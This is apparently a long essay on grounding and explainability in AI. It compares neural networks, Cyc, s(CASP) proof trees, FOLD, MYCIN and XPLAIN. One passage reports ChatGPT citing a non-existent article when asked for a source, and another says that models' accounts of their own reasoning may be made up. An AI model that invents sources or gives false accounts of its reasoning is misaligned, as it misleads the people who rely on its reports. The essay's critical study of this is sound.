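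Wu and colleagues trained networks from scratch on this material, with next-token prediction as the only task. For the test they wrote short scenes. In one, a note says that the child asked for a new book, and the child then says "I love this", with the next word left open. They compared how strongly the network expected the spoken word "book" in this scene and in scenes where the note mentioned a toy or some other object. Their measure is surprisal, s = −log P, where P is the probability the network gives to the word. For each word they calculated

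G(book) = average of [s("book" | another object in the note) − s("book" | book in the note)].

A positive G means the right object in the note makes the spoken word easier to predict. If the network gives "book" a probability of 20% after a note about a book and 5% after a note about a toy, the difference in log probability is log 4, or about 1.4 with natural logarithms. The test covered 100 common nouns, each in 10 contexts, with the other 99 nouns as mismatches.

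In transformers, G grew throughout training. To test whether the networks had only memorised which tokens occur together, Wu and colleagues counted how often both forms of each word appeared in the same stretch of 512 tokens. Early in training, these counts explained a growing share of the differences in G between words, but the share later fell while G kept rising. This rules out the simplest explanation based on word counts, but more complicated statistical patterns could still be responsible.

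Wu and colleagues then looked for where in the network this happens. In a 12-layer transformer, the note influenced the spoken word most in layers 7 to 9. Each attention layer has several units called heads. Wu and colleagues use the term "aggregate heads" for those in which at least 30% of the measured influence ran from the object in the note to the position just before the spoken word. In one example, a note mentions a horse and the child says "my favorite animal is the". A single head in layer 7 carries information from the horse in the note to the end of the sentence, where it raises the probability of the spoken word "horse".

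To test whether the network depends on these heads, Wu and colleagues switched them off by setting their outputs to zero. They ran a control in which they switched off equally many heads chosen at random from the same layers. At the end of training, when there were about seven aggregate heads on average, the results were:

| Heads switched off | Average surprisal of the right word |
|---|---|
| None | 4.77 |
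| Random heads | 4.76 |
| Aggregate heads | 5.62 |

If the logarithms are natural, the increase means that the typical probability of the right word fell by more than half. Switching off another group of heads, which collect information at the object's position in layers 3 and 4, did not have this effect.

An older type of network, the one-directional LSTM, failed the test. It reads from left to right and compresses what it has read into a running state. Its G stayed close to zero, while the word counts explained more and more of the small effect there was. Wu and colleagues attribute the failure to this compression and to the LSTM's inability to look up a particular earlier item. Compression can't be the whole explanation, because Mamba-2, a newer design, also carries a running state forward and passed the test.

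It is unclear how much of this is grounding. The "environment" in the transcripts consists of notes that people typed, so the network learned to connect one set of symbols with another. Harnad's learner could do the same with a bilingual dictionary in two unknown languages. Wu and colleagues call the setting a proxy and accept that one could describe the result as binding symbols together.

They therefore repeated the experiment with photographs. A vision network trained only on images turned each photograph into vectors, which replaced the notes. To create the mismatches, an image generator painted over the object. The effect was smaller but still present. With a stricter threshold of 90%, they identified about 13 aggregate heads late in training. Switching off these heads raised surprisal from 7.69 to 8.40, while switching off random heads raised it to 7.87.

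Using photographs brings the experiment closer to a case of reference. A real horse helped to cause the picture, and training kept the heads because they improved predictions by passing on information about the picture. A defender of the two conditions can therefore argue that both are met. A critic can answer that the network's function concerns patterns of pixels, and that nothing in its training distinguishes a horse from a good picture of one. Switching off the heads shows that the network uses the connection, but doesn't settle whether that connection is to the horse or only to the pixels.

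### Grounded but opaque

In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* The score is strong evidence of ability, but both sides of the grounding debate can accept it without changing their minds. Floridi and colleagues expect good answers from a system that draws on other people's grounding. On Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, a state can refer to something even if it is wrong most of the time. Many prey animals, for example, react to predators that aren't there, because a false alarm does less harm than a missed predator, but their alarm is still about predators.

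Even if the defenders are right about reference, the network's steps are no easier to see. Wu and colleagues needed specially prepared data, access to every attention weight and repeated interventions to learn how a small network gets from the mention of a horse in a note to the word "horse". They also found attention heads that behave similarly in LLaVA-1.5-7B, a full-scale model that handles images and text, but left a systematic causal test on models of that size for future work.

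Grounding could even make a network harder to explain. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that a model's states may be about features of the world that don't match any human concept, because its training rewarded different things from those that shaped our concepts. Othello-GPT is a mild example. It represents discs as "mine" and "yours" where a human observer would look for black and white, but researchers could describe that difference once they noticed it. If a state tracks something people have no word for, it would be grounded, but an accurate report of it would still mean little to the person asking for an explanation.

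## The case for logic programs as systems that explain themselves

*Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) lists as its first requirement that a trustworthy AI should be able to recount the reasoning behind any answer it gives. A neural network could fail this requirement even if its internal states refer to real things. If a user keeps asking "Why is that?", the replies should become increasingly basic until they reach first principles or facts that the system takes as given. Each fact and rule should come with its source. Lenat and Marcus admit that people seldom hold each other to this standard, but they do expect it in science and in important decisions about health or money.

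Explanation is first on Lenat and Marcus's list of 16 requirements, which also includes the ability to revise beliefs and to weigh arguments for and against an answer. They think language models struggle with most of these because training makes the models' output plausible but not necessarily correct. They mention a doctor who got an unexpected answer from ChatGPT and asked for a source. ChatGPT named an article that didn't exist, although the journal was real and the people it listed as authors had published there. Newer models may invent fewer sources, but even a real article may have had nothing to do with how the model arrived at its answer.

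### Cyc and its thousand reasoners

Lenat's attempt to meet these requirements was Cyc, a store of common-sense knowledge that the company Cycorp has built by hand over four decades. To decide what to put in, Cycorp's staff took random pieces of text and looked for things the writer expected every reader to know. If a text says that a horse entered a barn while "its head" was wet, readers know that the head belongs to the horse, but if "its roof" was wet, they know that the roof belongs to the barn. The staff then wrote rules stating that horses have heads and barns have roofs, and generalised them as far as they could, for example to "animals have heads". By 2023 this had taken about 2,000 person-years and produced tens of millions of rules and other statements.

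Tudor, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report in *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* that Cyc has more than 1,100 reasoners, which are programs that draw conclusions from its stored knowledge. Cyc has so many because a single general method was too slow for a logic nearly as expressive as English. Each reasoner handles one kind of problem quickly, such as solving linear equations or balancing a chemical equation. Lenat disclosed that more than a million queries in a row had fallen back on the general method and run out of time, so Cycorp switched it off about ten years before the paper appeared.

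Lenat and Marcus give an example of the kind of explanation they want. A person sees their daughter take her first step, and the system is asked whether the person is smiling. A daughter is one of a person's children, and people love their children. A first step is a significant accomplishment, an accomplishment by someone you love makes you happy, and happy people smile. The system uses this chain of rules to reach the answer "yes" and gives the same chain when asked why. Cyc has templates that turn such chains into what Lenat and Marcus call somewhat stilted but readable English.

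They call the chain an argument rather than a proof because nearly all of Cyc's rules hold only by default. If an argument uses ten rules that each hold in 95% of cases, and their exceptions are independent, all ten hold together only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). Arguments can also conflict. Fred probably speaks Spanish at home if he is a Spaniard, but probably speaks Basque if he lives in Vitoria, where (in their example) most people speak mainly Basque. Cyc collects the arguments on each side and prefers the more specific one.

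According to Lenat and Marcus, Cyc records every fact and rule used in an argument, along with its source. Outsiders can't easily check this, because Cyc is proprietary. Cyc's specialised reasoners also make it harder to say what a complete record would include. One of them computes in advance which places lie inside which others, so when someone asks whether Austin is in the Milky Way, it looks up the answer. A chain of places from Austin to the galaxy would justify that answer, but a faithful account of how Cyc reached it would also have to mention the lookup.

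### Pairing Cyc with a language model

In his obituary for Lenat, *doug lenat 1950 2023*, Marcus (2023) describes the paper they wrote together as in part a call to reconcile the symbolic tradition with language models. Cyc often lacks the knowledge to answer a question, and it can't converse as fluently or as quickly as a chatbot. The paper therefore suggests several ways to combine Cyc with language models. Cyc could check a model's statements, or generate millions of common-sense sentences to train it on. A model could draft new rules for Cyc. When Lenat and Marcus tried this with GPT-3, the draft looked nearly right at first, but it had a date touching a blue object. Cyc could also supply the explanations that language models can't give.

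The last suggestion can mean two different things. In a project with the Cleveland Clinic, statistical methods linked mutations in patients' DNA to their diseases, and Cyc looked for a causal chain behind each link. In one example, a mutation affects a protein, and about ten steps later the patient develops early osteoporosis. Such a chain also implies other effects, such as slightly raised vitamin D levels, which researchers can check for in the patient data. The chain is a useful explanation of the disease, but it doesn't describe how the statistical program found the link.

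In the same way, if a language model gives an answer and Cyc then finds an argument for it, the argument may be a good reason to believe the answer, but it doesn't faithfully explain what the model did. The logical reasoner has to produce the answer itself for its argument to be a faithful explanation.

### How s(CASP) answers a query

Tudor and colleagues agree that systems should explain themselves but consider Cyc too complex and too closed. They instead propose s(CASP), an open-source answer set programming system that relies on a few general mechanisms. It answers a query in the following steps.

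1. Before any query, a compiler adds rules for when each predicate is false. These are its dual rules.
2. A user poses a query, and s(CASP) works backwards from it, without instantiation, through the original rules and the dual rules.
3. It checks that the result doesn't violate any global constraint, such as a rule that nobody can sit and stand at the same time.
4. It returns a partial answer set. An answer set is a consistent set of conclusions that the program supports, and the partial version contains only the conclusions that the query needs.
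5. It prints the successful search as a proof tree and can translate the tree into English with fixed phrases.

An example from Arias and colleagues shows the benefit of skipping instantiation. Bob goes to the opera on any day when he isn't at home, stays at home on any day when he isn't at the opera, and always stays at home on Monday. Given the query `?- opera(A)`, for when Bob can go to the opera, s(CASP) returns a single answer, any A except Monday, without a list of the days. A solver-based ASP system that replaces A with the seven days finds 64 answer sets, because Bob can be either at the opera or at home on each of the other six days.

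The printed explanation for this answer is circular. Bob goes to the opera because he doesn't stay at home, and he doesn't stay at home because "it is assumed that" he goes to the opera. The explanation is faithful, since the program allows either choice and s(CASP) had to assume one, but it gives no reason for Bob to go to the opera.

### Proving that a penguin does not fly

The bird program had no fact stating that Pengu is a bird. With that fact added, as in a similar example from Tudor and colleagues, it becomes:

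```
bird(tweety).
bird(pengu).
penguin(pengu).
flies(X) :- bird(X), not ab(X).
ab(X) :- penguin(X).
```

An ordinary logic programming system would answer `?- flies(pengu)` with only "no", because it has no successful proof to print. In s(CASP), a user can ask `?- not flies(pengu)` and get a proof of the negative answer.

The proof needs a dual rule for `flies`. The compiler first treats the rules for a predicate as complete, so that a thing flies if and only if it is a bird and is not abnormal. It then negates both sides. By De Morgan's laws, "not (A and B)" is the same as "not A, or not B", which gives

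¬flies(X) ↔ ¬bird(X) ∨ ab(X).

Something therefore fails to fly if it is not a bird or if it is abnormal. Without the auxiliary names that the compiler adds, the dual rules look like this:

```
not flies(X) :- not bird(X).
not flies(X) :- bird(X), ab(X).
not bird(X)  :- X \= tweety, X \= pengu.
```

The sign `\=` means "is different from". In the second rule, `ab(X)` alone would be enough, but the compiler adds `bird(X)` so that the two rules never cover the same case, which avoids repeated searches and duplicate explanations.

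Worked by hand, the query `?- not flies(pengu)` goes as follows.

1. The first dual rule requires `not bird(pengu)`. This would require Pengu to be different from Pengu, so the attempt fails.
2. The second rule requires `bird(pengu)`, which is a fact, and `ab(pengu)`.
3. The rule for `ab` reduces `ab(pengu)` to `penguin(pengu)`, which is also a fact. The query succeeds.

The partial answer set is `{not flies(pengu), bird(pengu), ab(pengu), penguin(pengu)}`. It doesn't mention Tweety, because nothing about Tweety affects the answer. The proof tree follows the steps of the search:

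```
not flies(pengu) :-
    bird(pengu),
    ab(pengu) :-
        penguin(pengu).
```

Arias and colleagues give the standard phrases for turning such a tree into English. The sign `:-` becomes "because", a comma becomes "and", and `not` becomes "there is no evidence that". Applied to this tree, they give:

```
there is no evidence that 'flies' holds (for pengu), because
    'bird' holds (for pengu), and
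    'ab' holds (for pengu), because
        'penguin' holds (for pengu).
```

Without the fact `bird(pengu)`, the first dual rule would have succeeded instead, and the explanation would have been that there is no evidence that Pengu is a bird.

A programmer can also write a phrase for each predicate, and the same tree then reads:

```
pengu does not fly, because
    pengu is a bird, and
    pengu is an exception to the rule that birds fly, because
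        pengu is a penguin.
```

This version is easier to read, but it makes a stronger claim. The proof established only that the program doesn't support `flies(pengu)`, and the programmer's wording turned this into a denial. When the difference matters, s(CASP) has a second kind of negation for explicit evidence that something is false. The rule `-flies(X) :- penguin(X)` states that penguins don't fly, and the compiler adds a constraint that prevents `flies` and `-flies` from both being true of the same animal.

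Arias and colleagues also tried the method on a program that recommends treatments for chronic heart failure and encodes nearly 80 pages of rules. When they asked about ACE inhibitors, a common type of heart drug, the explanation included the stage of the patient's disease and a measurement of how well the heart pumps. It also listed no evidence of danger, because there was no evidence that the patient was pregnant or had a history of angioedema, a kind of swelling. A doctor who knows the patient can check whether either condition is missing from the record. Printing the explanation slowed the program by at most 15%.

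### A report card by the system's developers

In June 2025, Tudor and colleagues graded Cyc, deep learning and s(CASP) on Lenat and Marcus's 16 requirements and two they added. They passed Cyc and s(CASP) on explanation and failed deep learning. They gave s(CASP) full marks on everything except analogy, where it got partial marks.

s(CASP) passes because of its proof trees. Tudor and colleagues argue that language models fail because their answers to "why?" may describe a different solution or be made up. Claude's account of how it adds is an example. But other experiments found that models' explanations help predict their behaviour, so a simple fail is too coarse a grade. It also doesn't fit Jacovi and Goldberg's view that faithfulness comes in degrees.

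The grades are the authors' own judgement, and two of them, Arias and Gupta, have a stake in the result because they helped to develop s(CASP). The group did not run a comparative test, such as putting the same questions to all three systems and having users judge the explanations. Some of the other marks are hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusions. The paper gives s(CASP) full marks for broad and deep knowledge and fails Cyc, yet it lists building a large store of common-sense knowledge, "like Cyc already possesses", as future work. It also gives s(CASP) full marks for speed while calling for faster execution.

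Some evidence from outside the group suggests that s(CASP) is usable in a regulated product. Forsante, a Finnish company, uses it in a guide to delivering the drug clozapine, and the guide is certified under the EU's rules for medical devices. This doesn't show how well people understand the system's proofs.

### Rules learned from examples

Cyc took 2,000 person-years of work, which is a strong argument against writing every rule by hand. FOLD and related algorithms instead learn rules from examples. FOLD, for example, learned the two rules of the bird program from four animals. These algorithms output logic programs, so s(CASP) can print proofs from learned rules just as it does from hand-written ones.

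The algorithm can keep learning as data are added. If the data also included an ostrich that doesn't fly, the algorithm could add `ab(X) :- ostrich(X)` without changing the other rules. Exceptions can also have exceptions. Later algorithms in the family handle mixed numerical and categorical data and tasks with more than two possible answers, and NeSyFOLD extends the approach to images.

A learned rule can be wrong if the data is misleading. If the examples also recorded that the penguin lives in a zoo and the birds that fly don't, the rule `ab(X) :- in_zoo(X)` would fit them just as well, and a proof that used it would have no gaps. But a person who reads the rule can see that it is wrong and replace it, which Tudor and colleagues count as an advantage of the format. A neural network could learn the same false connection, and it would be much harder to find among the weights.

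### Interpretable models instead of explanations

FOLD's rules can serve as the model that makes the decisions, or as a surrogate for an opaque model. In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued for the first option in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. A simple explanation of an opaque model must be wrong in some cases. If it were right in every case, it would be equivalent to the model, and people could use the explanation instead.

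One of her examples was COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. A few if-then rules about age, sex and previous offences were about as accurate as COMPAS on data from Florida. A defendant can read and dispute these rules, but has no comparable way to challenge a secret formula.

Rudin denied that people generally have to give up accuracy to get a model they can understand, at least when the data consist of meaningful features such as age or number of arrests. In *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2022), Lesia Semenova, Rudin and Ronald Parr argued that this is because many problems have a large number of different models that are about equally accurate, and if there are enough of them, some are likely to be simple. This doesn't guarantee a simple model for every problem, and it helps less with photographs or raw text,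 where the input is pixels or words and nobody has yet defined the features that a rule could mention. Tudor and colleagues claim that the FOLD algorithms are about as accurate as deep learning, but they don't give figures. Any loss of accuracy therefore has to be measured for each task.

### A robot that solves the puzzle

Good performance is not evidence of good explanation, but supporters of hybrid systems also cite results that concern only performance. For example, in *The Price Is Not Right*, Duggan, Lorang and colleagues (2026) had a simulated robot arm play a version of the Towers of Hanoi. The robot has to move a tower of blocks from one platform to another, one block at a time, without putting a larger block on a smaller one.

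They compared two kinds of controller. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. The other controller combines a symbolic planner, which works out the sequence of moves, with neural networks that locate the blocks and move the arm. Duggan and colleagues also tested a version of the VLA that received its instructions one step at a time from a correct plan. The success rates were:

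| Task | VLA alone | VLA with a correct plan | Symbolic planner with neural control |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single move | 87% | 59.6% | 99% |
| Three blocks | 34% | 0% | 95% |
| Four blocks | 0% | 0% | 78% |

The hybrid also needed much less training. It learned from 50 demonstrations of simple stacking, while the VLAs learned from 300 that included complete games. Training either VLA took nearly 80 times as much energy as training the hybrid.

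Most of the gap on three blocks could come from inaccurate movements rather than a lack of symbolic reasoning. The puzzle takes seven moves. If each move succeeds 87% of the time independently of the others, all seven succeed about 38% of the time, and at 99% they succeed about 93% of the time. Both figures are close to the actual results. The calculation is rough, since the VLA alone tended either to fail early or to finish the game, but Duggan and colleagues also attribute its failures mainly to inaccurate movements. The four-block puzzle is better evidence for the planner. None of the systems had trained on it, and both VLAs seemed to repeat the movements for three blocks, while the planner worked out a new sequence.

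In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus treats the study as support for hybrids, though he concedes that this hybrid is purpose-built and that the approach is no panacea. *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (2026) reports that a newer system, which also uses a symbolic planner, completed 94.5% to 99.5% of tasks in a simulated household. These figures are also success rates, and they don't measure whether anyone could learn from the system why it acted as it did.

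A symbolic plan can explain some of a robot's behaviour, such as why it moved the small block before the larger one underneath. It can't explain why the gripper missed a block, because neural networks control the arm. It can also mislead when the robot departs from the plan. In the four-block puzzle, the correct plan called for the VLA to put the top block on the middle platform, but the VLA carried it towards the one on the right. Someone who used the plan to explain that movement would have given the reason for moving the block to the middle platform instead.

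## The objection that written rules only move the interpretive work

Sceptics accept that the proof about Pengu shows the steps correctly. They object that people still have to interpret a logic program when they write and read its rules.

### Renaming the predicates

The complaint about names comes from inside symbolic AI. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, McDermott (1976) ridiculed several habits of AI researchers, including some of his own. One was using "wishful mnemonics". Ireson-Paine's later summary of the paper, also titled *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, describes these as names for what a programmer would like part of a program to do instead of what it does. If a programmer calls a procedure `understand`, people may come to believe that it understands something, although it would do the same under any other name.

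McDermott's examples included semantic networks, diagrams of concepts joined by labelled links. A program might connect HAPPINESS to STATE-OF-MIND with a link called IS-A, but contain nothing else about happiness. McDermott suggested replacing key names with "gensyms", meaningless names that a computer generates, to see whether the programmer still admires the system. Replacing STATE-OF-MIND gives IS-A(HAPPINESS, G1073), which is much less impressive. In *Truly Part of You*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences, the AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky replaces all the names. He points out that the suggestive English names don't come back once they are deleted, and nobody could tell whether G1071(G1072, G1073) is about happiness, hamburgers or apples.

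An earlier renaming of the bird program left its proof steps unchanged. The version with the fact that Pengu is a bird looks like this after the same treatment:

```
g2(c1).
g2(c2).
g4(c2).
g1(X) :- g2(X), not g3(X).
g3(X) :- g4(X).
```

The query `?- not g1(c2)` succeeds just as `?- not flies(pengu)` did, but with the standard phrases of s(CASP) the explanation becomes:

```
there is no evidence that 'g1' holds (for c2), because
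    'g2' holds (for c2), and
    'g3' holds (for c2), because
        'g4' holds (for c2).
```

The proof is just as faithful without the names, but nobody could learn from it why a penguin doesn't fly. Nearly everything that made it an explanation about birds came from the names.

The statement that Pengu "is an exception to the rule that birds fly" relied even more on the programmer. The system would still print it if the programmer had attached it to the wrong predicate. Swartout (1983) describes a similar weakness in *XPLAIN*, in programs that store their explanations as ready-made text. Programmers can change the code without changing the text, so it is hard to keep the two consistent.

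Yudkowsky also asks whether a system could regenerate a piece of knowledge after someone deleted it. A program that merely stores the fact that seven plus six is thirteen can't recover it until a person enters it again. Likewise, the hand-written bird program couldn't restore a deleted rule about penguins. FOLD could learn the rule again from its four animals, but it couldn't recover the words. The examples already contained the labels `bird` and `penguin`, and the name FOLD supplied, `ab0`, is little more than a serial number.

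NeSyFOLD, the version for images, shows the same division of labour. Rader and Russo (2025), in *A Survey of Neurosymbolic Answer Set Programming*, explain that NeSyFOLD trains a neural network to classify scenes and then extracts rules from the network's last layer. The terms in these rules stand for patterns of activity that roughly correspond to objects. People supplied the names of the objects by labelling regions of the images by hand.

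### What a set of formulas leaves open

The rules may determine what a program is about if the names don't. In 1978 the AI researcher Patrick Hayes proposed writing down common-sense knowledge in first-order logic, which has variables and the words "all" and "some". McDermott (1987) writes in *A critique of pure reason* that Hayes suggested researchers could use the logician Alfred Tarski's semantics to study such knowledge without building programs. McDermott attacks this reliance on logic in the essay, but had once supported it, as Reichgelt (1987) points out in a review.

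Tarski's semantics makes it possible to say exactly what a set of formulas leaves open. An interpretation chooses a collection of objects, assigns one of them to each constant, and assigns a set of them to each predicate. The statement `bird(tweety)` is true under an interpretation if the object assigned to `tweety` belongs to the set assigned to `bird`. The formulas rule out any interpretation that makes one of them false, but they usually leave many others. Here are two for the renamed program:

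| Symbol | Birds | Library |
|---|---|---|
| `c1` | Tweety | a novel |
| `c2` | Pengu | an encyclopedia |
| `g2` | is a bird | belongs to the library |
| `g4` | is a penguin | is a reference work |
| `g3` | is an exception | must stay in the building |
| `g1` | flies | can be borrowed |

In the library, a book can be borrowed if it belongs to the library and doesn't have to stay in the building. Reference works have to stay. The facts and rules are true there, and so are the program's conclusions that the novel can be borrowed and the encyclopedia can't. Nothing in the program makes its proof about `c2` a proof about a penguin instead of an encyclopedia.

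More rules would exclude the library, but some alternative always remains. Take any interpretation that makes all the formulas true, and pair each of its objects d with a different replacement, π(d). In the new interpretation, a constant that named d names π(d), and for every predicate P,

P is true of π(d) exactly when P was true of d.

Relations between objects carry over in the same way, so every simple statement keeps its truth value. Statements that combine simple ones with "and", "or" and "not" also keep their truth values, and statements about all or some objects do too, because every object has a replacement. Even a million formulas about birds would be equally true of anything we could pair off with the birds and their surroundings in this way.

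The formulas therefore describe a structure without determining which things make it up. The colour wheel raised the same difficulty for neural networks. So Harnad's grounding problem also applies to logic programs, and adding more formulas isn't enough to solve it.

This has practical consequences too. In the spring of 1979, Swartout had medical students and fellows try a program that advised doctors on doses of the heart drug digitalis, and he recorded their questions. Some asked how the program calculated a value, some asked why its recommendation was sensible, and some asked what its words meant. One user had to answer "Is the renal function stable?" for a patient whose kidney function was abnormal but not changing. The user couldn't tell whether "stable" applied, and Swartout had to explain that it did.

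The trial was informal, and Swartout didn't analyse the questions statistically. But it shows that users ask about reference as well as steps and warrant. To answer a question about reference, a system would need a model of how the user's understanding of a word might differ from its own. Swartout didn't attempt this in his own system, XPLAIN.

### The missing reason in MYCIN

MYCIN, a medical expert system from the 1970s, could report its steps well. In one consultation it asked whether a patient was a "compromised host", meaning someone with weakened defences against infection. The user typed WHY, and MYCIN replied that the answer would help determine whether the patient was immunosuppressed. The user typed WHY again, and MYCIN replied that this would help determine whether the patient had received steroids. After a third WHY, it cited a rule linking steroids to certain bacteria that cause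 meningitis. MYCIN found each reply by looking up which rule needed the information and what that rule would conclude.

Clancey (1983), in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, describes what happened when he tried to teach medical students with these rules, in a program called GUIDON. One of the rules was:

"If the patient is less than 8 years old, don't prescribe tetracycline."

Tetracycline is an antibiotic that accumulates in growing bones and can permanently discolour a child's teeth. That is the reason for the rule, but MYCIN contained no mention of it. The program could apply the rule correctly and report that it had done so, but it couldn't explain to a student why the rule was right. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993), Clancey recalls that when he joined the project in 1975, he knew what all the words in the rule meant but couldn't see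 why it was correct.

The missing reason matters most when a rule shouldn't apply. An earlier version of Clancey's study, *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, points out that experts can break a rule in unusual cases because they can reason about its justification. Suppose tetracycline were the only drug that worked against a child's life-threatening infection. A doctor who knew the rule was meant to prevent discoloured teeth could decide the risk was worth taking. Someone with only MYCIN's proof couldn't tell whether the drug would stain the child's teeth or kill the child.

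MYCIN's rules left out other things that readers were likely to assume. The program could conclude that *E. coli* was causing an infection, but Clancey found no statement in it that *E. coli* is a bacterium. The rule about steroids gave *E. coli* a weight of 0.4. Although this looks like a probability, the weights in such rules generally combined how likely a cause was with how important it was to consider when choosing a treatment. The rule didn't record how much each contributed to the number.

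Even the order of MYCIN's questions could mislead a student. A doctor might have a good reason to ask about alcoholism before steroids, but MYCIN tried the relevant rules in the order people had entered them.

Asking the experts for their reasons did not always help, because physicians often couldn't explain why rules they believed and followed were correct. Clancey thought they didn't usually go through the reasons, since the steps between "young child" and "no tetracycline" are the same for every patient. MYCIN's rules therefore recorded efficient habits that worked without the reasons, so writing them down didn't mean cutting out a chain of reasoning.

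Deciding how much of the reason to include is also hard. An explanation of the tetracycline rule could describe how the drug binds to growing bone, and then the chemistry of that process. Clancey argued that people are satisfied when an explanation reaches something familiar. For example, hardly anyone asks why a child shouldn't have black teeth. But a familiar explanation can be wrong. Medical students learned to associate low glucose in the spinal fluid with bacterial meningitis by thinking of bacteria eating the glucose. Biologists later discredited this account, although it still helped students remember the rule.

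Clancey also describes a program that restated 40 of MYCIN's meningitis rules as steps in an infection. One step was that alcoholism can let organisms from the mouth and throat reach the lungs. This explanation was better than the bare rule, but the reader still had to know that the bacterium in question normally lives in the mouth and throat, and that it travels through the blood from the lungs to the membranes around the brain.

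### Building a program from its reasons

Swartout compared ordinary expert systems to a cook who follows a recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for. The designers had reasons for the rules, but they left those reasons out of the program because it worked without them. His solution was to have a computer write the program and record how it did so.

XPLAIN generated its programs from two bodies of knowledge. The "domain model" contained facts, such as that low potassium in the blood makes other parts of the heart more likely to take over from its natural pacemaker. Digitalis has the same effect, and the combination can cause a dangerous irregular heartbeat. The "domain principles" contained general methods, such as how to anticipate a drug's harmful effects. XPLAIN started from the goal "Administer Digitalis" and divided it into more specific goals, using the principles to decide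 what to do and the model to fill in the details. It continued until it reached operations the computer could carry out, and stored the whole tree of goals.

When a user asked why the earlier digitalis program requested the patient's calcium level, it gave only the procedural answer that it was checking sensitivity due to calcium, a step in beginning therapy. The program that XPLAIN wrote answered a similar question about potassium by describing the risk to the heart, and added that it would reduce the dose if potassium was low. When it then asked about calcium, it gave a shorter explanation that pointed out the similarity to potassium.

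XPLAIN used these reasons to write the program, so they are not just a plausible story added later. XPLAIN therefore meets some of the demand for warrant. But people wrote the domain model and the principles, and XPLAIN stores no reasons for those. A user can learn from the program that it reduces the dose because low potassium affects the heart, but not why anyone should believe that low potassium has this effect. If the program needs numerical weights, XPLAIN prompts the developer for them.

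Recorded reasons can also help developers find mistakes. *Representation and Use of Explicit Justifications for Knowledge Base Refinement* (Smith, Mitchell and colleagues, 1985) discusses how a system could use these reasons to trace a failure to a faulty belief behind a rule.

By 1993 Clancey had come to doubt that a justification could objectively record why a rule is true. People can find many arguments for or against the same rule as circumstances change. He preferred to call the record a "design rationale" and thought it should include what was wrong with the previous version of the model in use. This aim is more modest, but such a record would help a later reader decide whether the rule still suits the situation.

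### How much people still write by hand

Modern systems can learn some of their rules, so the objection would lose force if people no longer had to supply much knowledge. Rader and Russo examined how 23 systems that combine neural networks or language models with answer set programming, nearly all from 2020 onwards, obtained their logical rules:

| Source of the rules | Number of systems |
|---|---|
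| People write the logic program in advance | 11 |
| A program learns rules within hand-made templates and background knowledge | 6 |
| The system generates all of its rules | 6 |

The templates can contain much of the answer. In one standard task, a system is given two images of handwritten digits and their sum, and has to learn to recognise the digits and add them. Rader and Russo print a typical template for the logical part. It specifies that the digits run from 0 to 9, that the results run from 0 to 18, and that each pair has exactly one result. It allows the learned rule to use only a single digit or the sum of two digits. The system still has to find the right rule, but people have already limited it to very few possibilities, one of which is addition. In some experiments the researchers also included subtraction and multiplication, which makes the search harder but still very narrow.

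Even the six systems that generate all their rules depend on people in other ways. NeSyFOLD gets its names from human labels, and the other five use language models. For most of these five, researchers put solved examples in the prompt, and those examples contain some of the knowledge. In one case, the prompt contained all the necessary rules, and most of the errors came from the model miscopying them.

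Rader and Russo consider this dependence a limit on the field, because background knowledge takes a lot of work to write down and is sometimes impossible to obtain. The dependence can also help with explanation, since a hand-written rule at least has an author who might know the reason for it, while a learned rule has examples to support it but possibly nobody who can say why the pattern holds. Neither kind of rule guarantees that a network has learned the right concepts to use with it.

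### What the replies answer

Supporters of logic programs can answer the complaint about names by pointing out that English names are public. If a program contains `bird(bat7)`, anyone who knows that `bat7` is a bat can object. McDermott's test removes the English names that make this objection possible. A good name can be a claim about how people should use the symbol, which they can compare with the rules, so it isn't necessarily wishful.

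This is a good reply to the charge that names are only decoration, but it doesn't show that the program connects the names to anything. The meaning of `bird` in a program comes from speakers of English, much as Floridi and colleagues think it does in a language model, and a chatbot's words are just as public. The logic program's advantage is that its procedure treats a symbol as the same one wherever it appears in the rules, so a person who corrects an entry can work out which proofs will change.

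Another reply is that richer sets of rules exclude more misreadings. If the program also contained rules about eggs, feathers and migration, it would no longer fit a library. Yudkowsky mentions a related point by the philosopher Donald Davidson. If someone believes that "beavers" are pure white, live in deserts and weigh 300 pounds, those beliefs aren't about beavers, so they aren't false beliefs about beavers either. Beliefs are about a particular thing partly because enough of them are true of it.

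This reply addresses reference and also weakens Yudkowsky's claim that deleted names don't grow back. If someone scrambled the names in Cyc, a patient reader might work out which symbol meant "horse". But that reader, like Harnad's codebreaker, would already know a language. The argument about replacing every object still holds if nothing outside the rules fixes what any of the terms refer to. Richer rules can rule out many mistakes once a person or a sensor has fixed some of the terms, but they can't fix the first terms. A very large set of rules may also be harder for people to check.

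Supporters can defend the warrant for written rules by saying that someone is answerable for each one. If every rule comes with its source, as Lenat and Marcus want, a user who doubts a rule can ask its author for the reason. Clancey once labelled a printout of Mycin's rules "What Mycin Knows", but later thought the label should have described them as the team's representations of what three named doctors knew. The original label was a wishful mnemonic for the whole program, and a reader of the corrected one would know whom to ask.

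Knowing who wrote a rule makes it possible to challenge it, but the author may not have a good answer, and the rule may still be wrong. The doctors Clancey consulted often couldn't justify their own rules. Tudor and colleagues also warn that the people who wrote Cyc's rules may have introduced biases that are hard to notice, and that Cyc could spread them by drawing new conclusions from those rules.

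Supporters have a more complete answer in law and tax. The tetracycline rule is right only if the drug harms children's teeth, whereas a tax exemption for incomes below a certain amount holds because the legislature enacted it. A person can think the law is unfair and still accept it as the reason they owe nothing. For this kind of question, the written rule is itself the justification, so a proof that cites it contains the reason the user needs.

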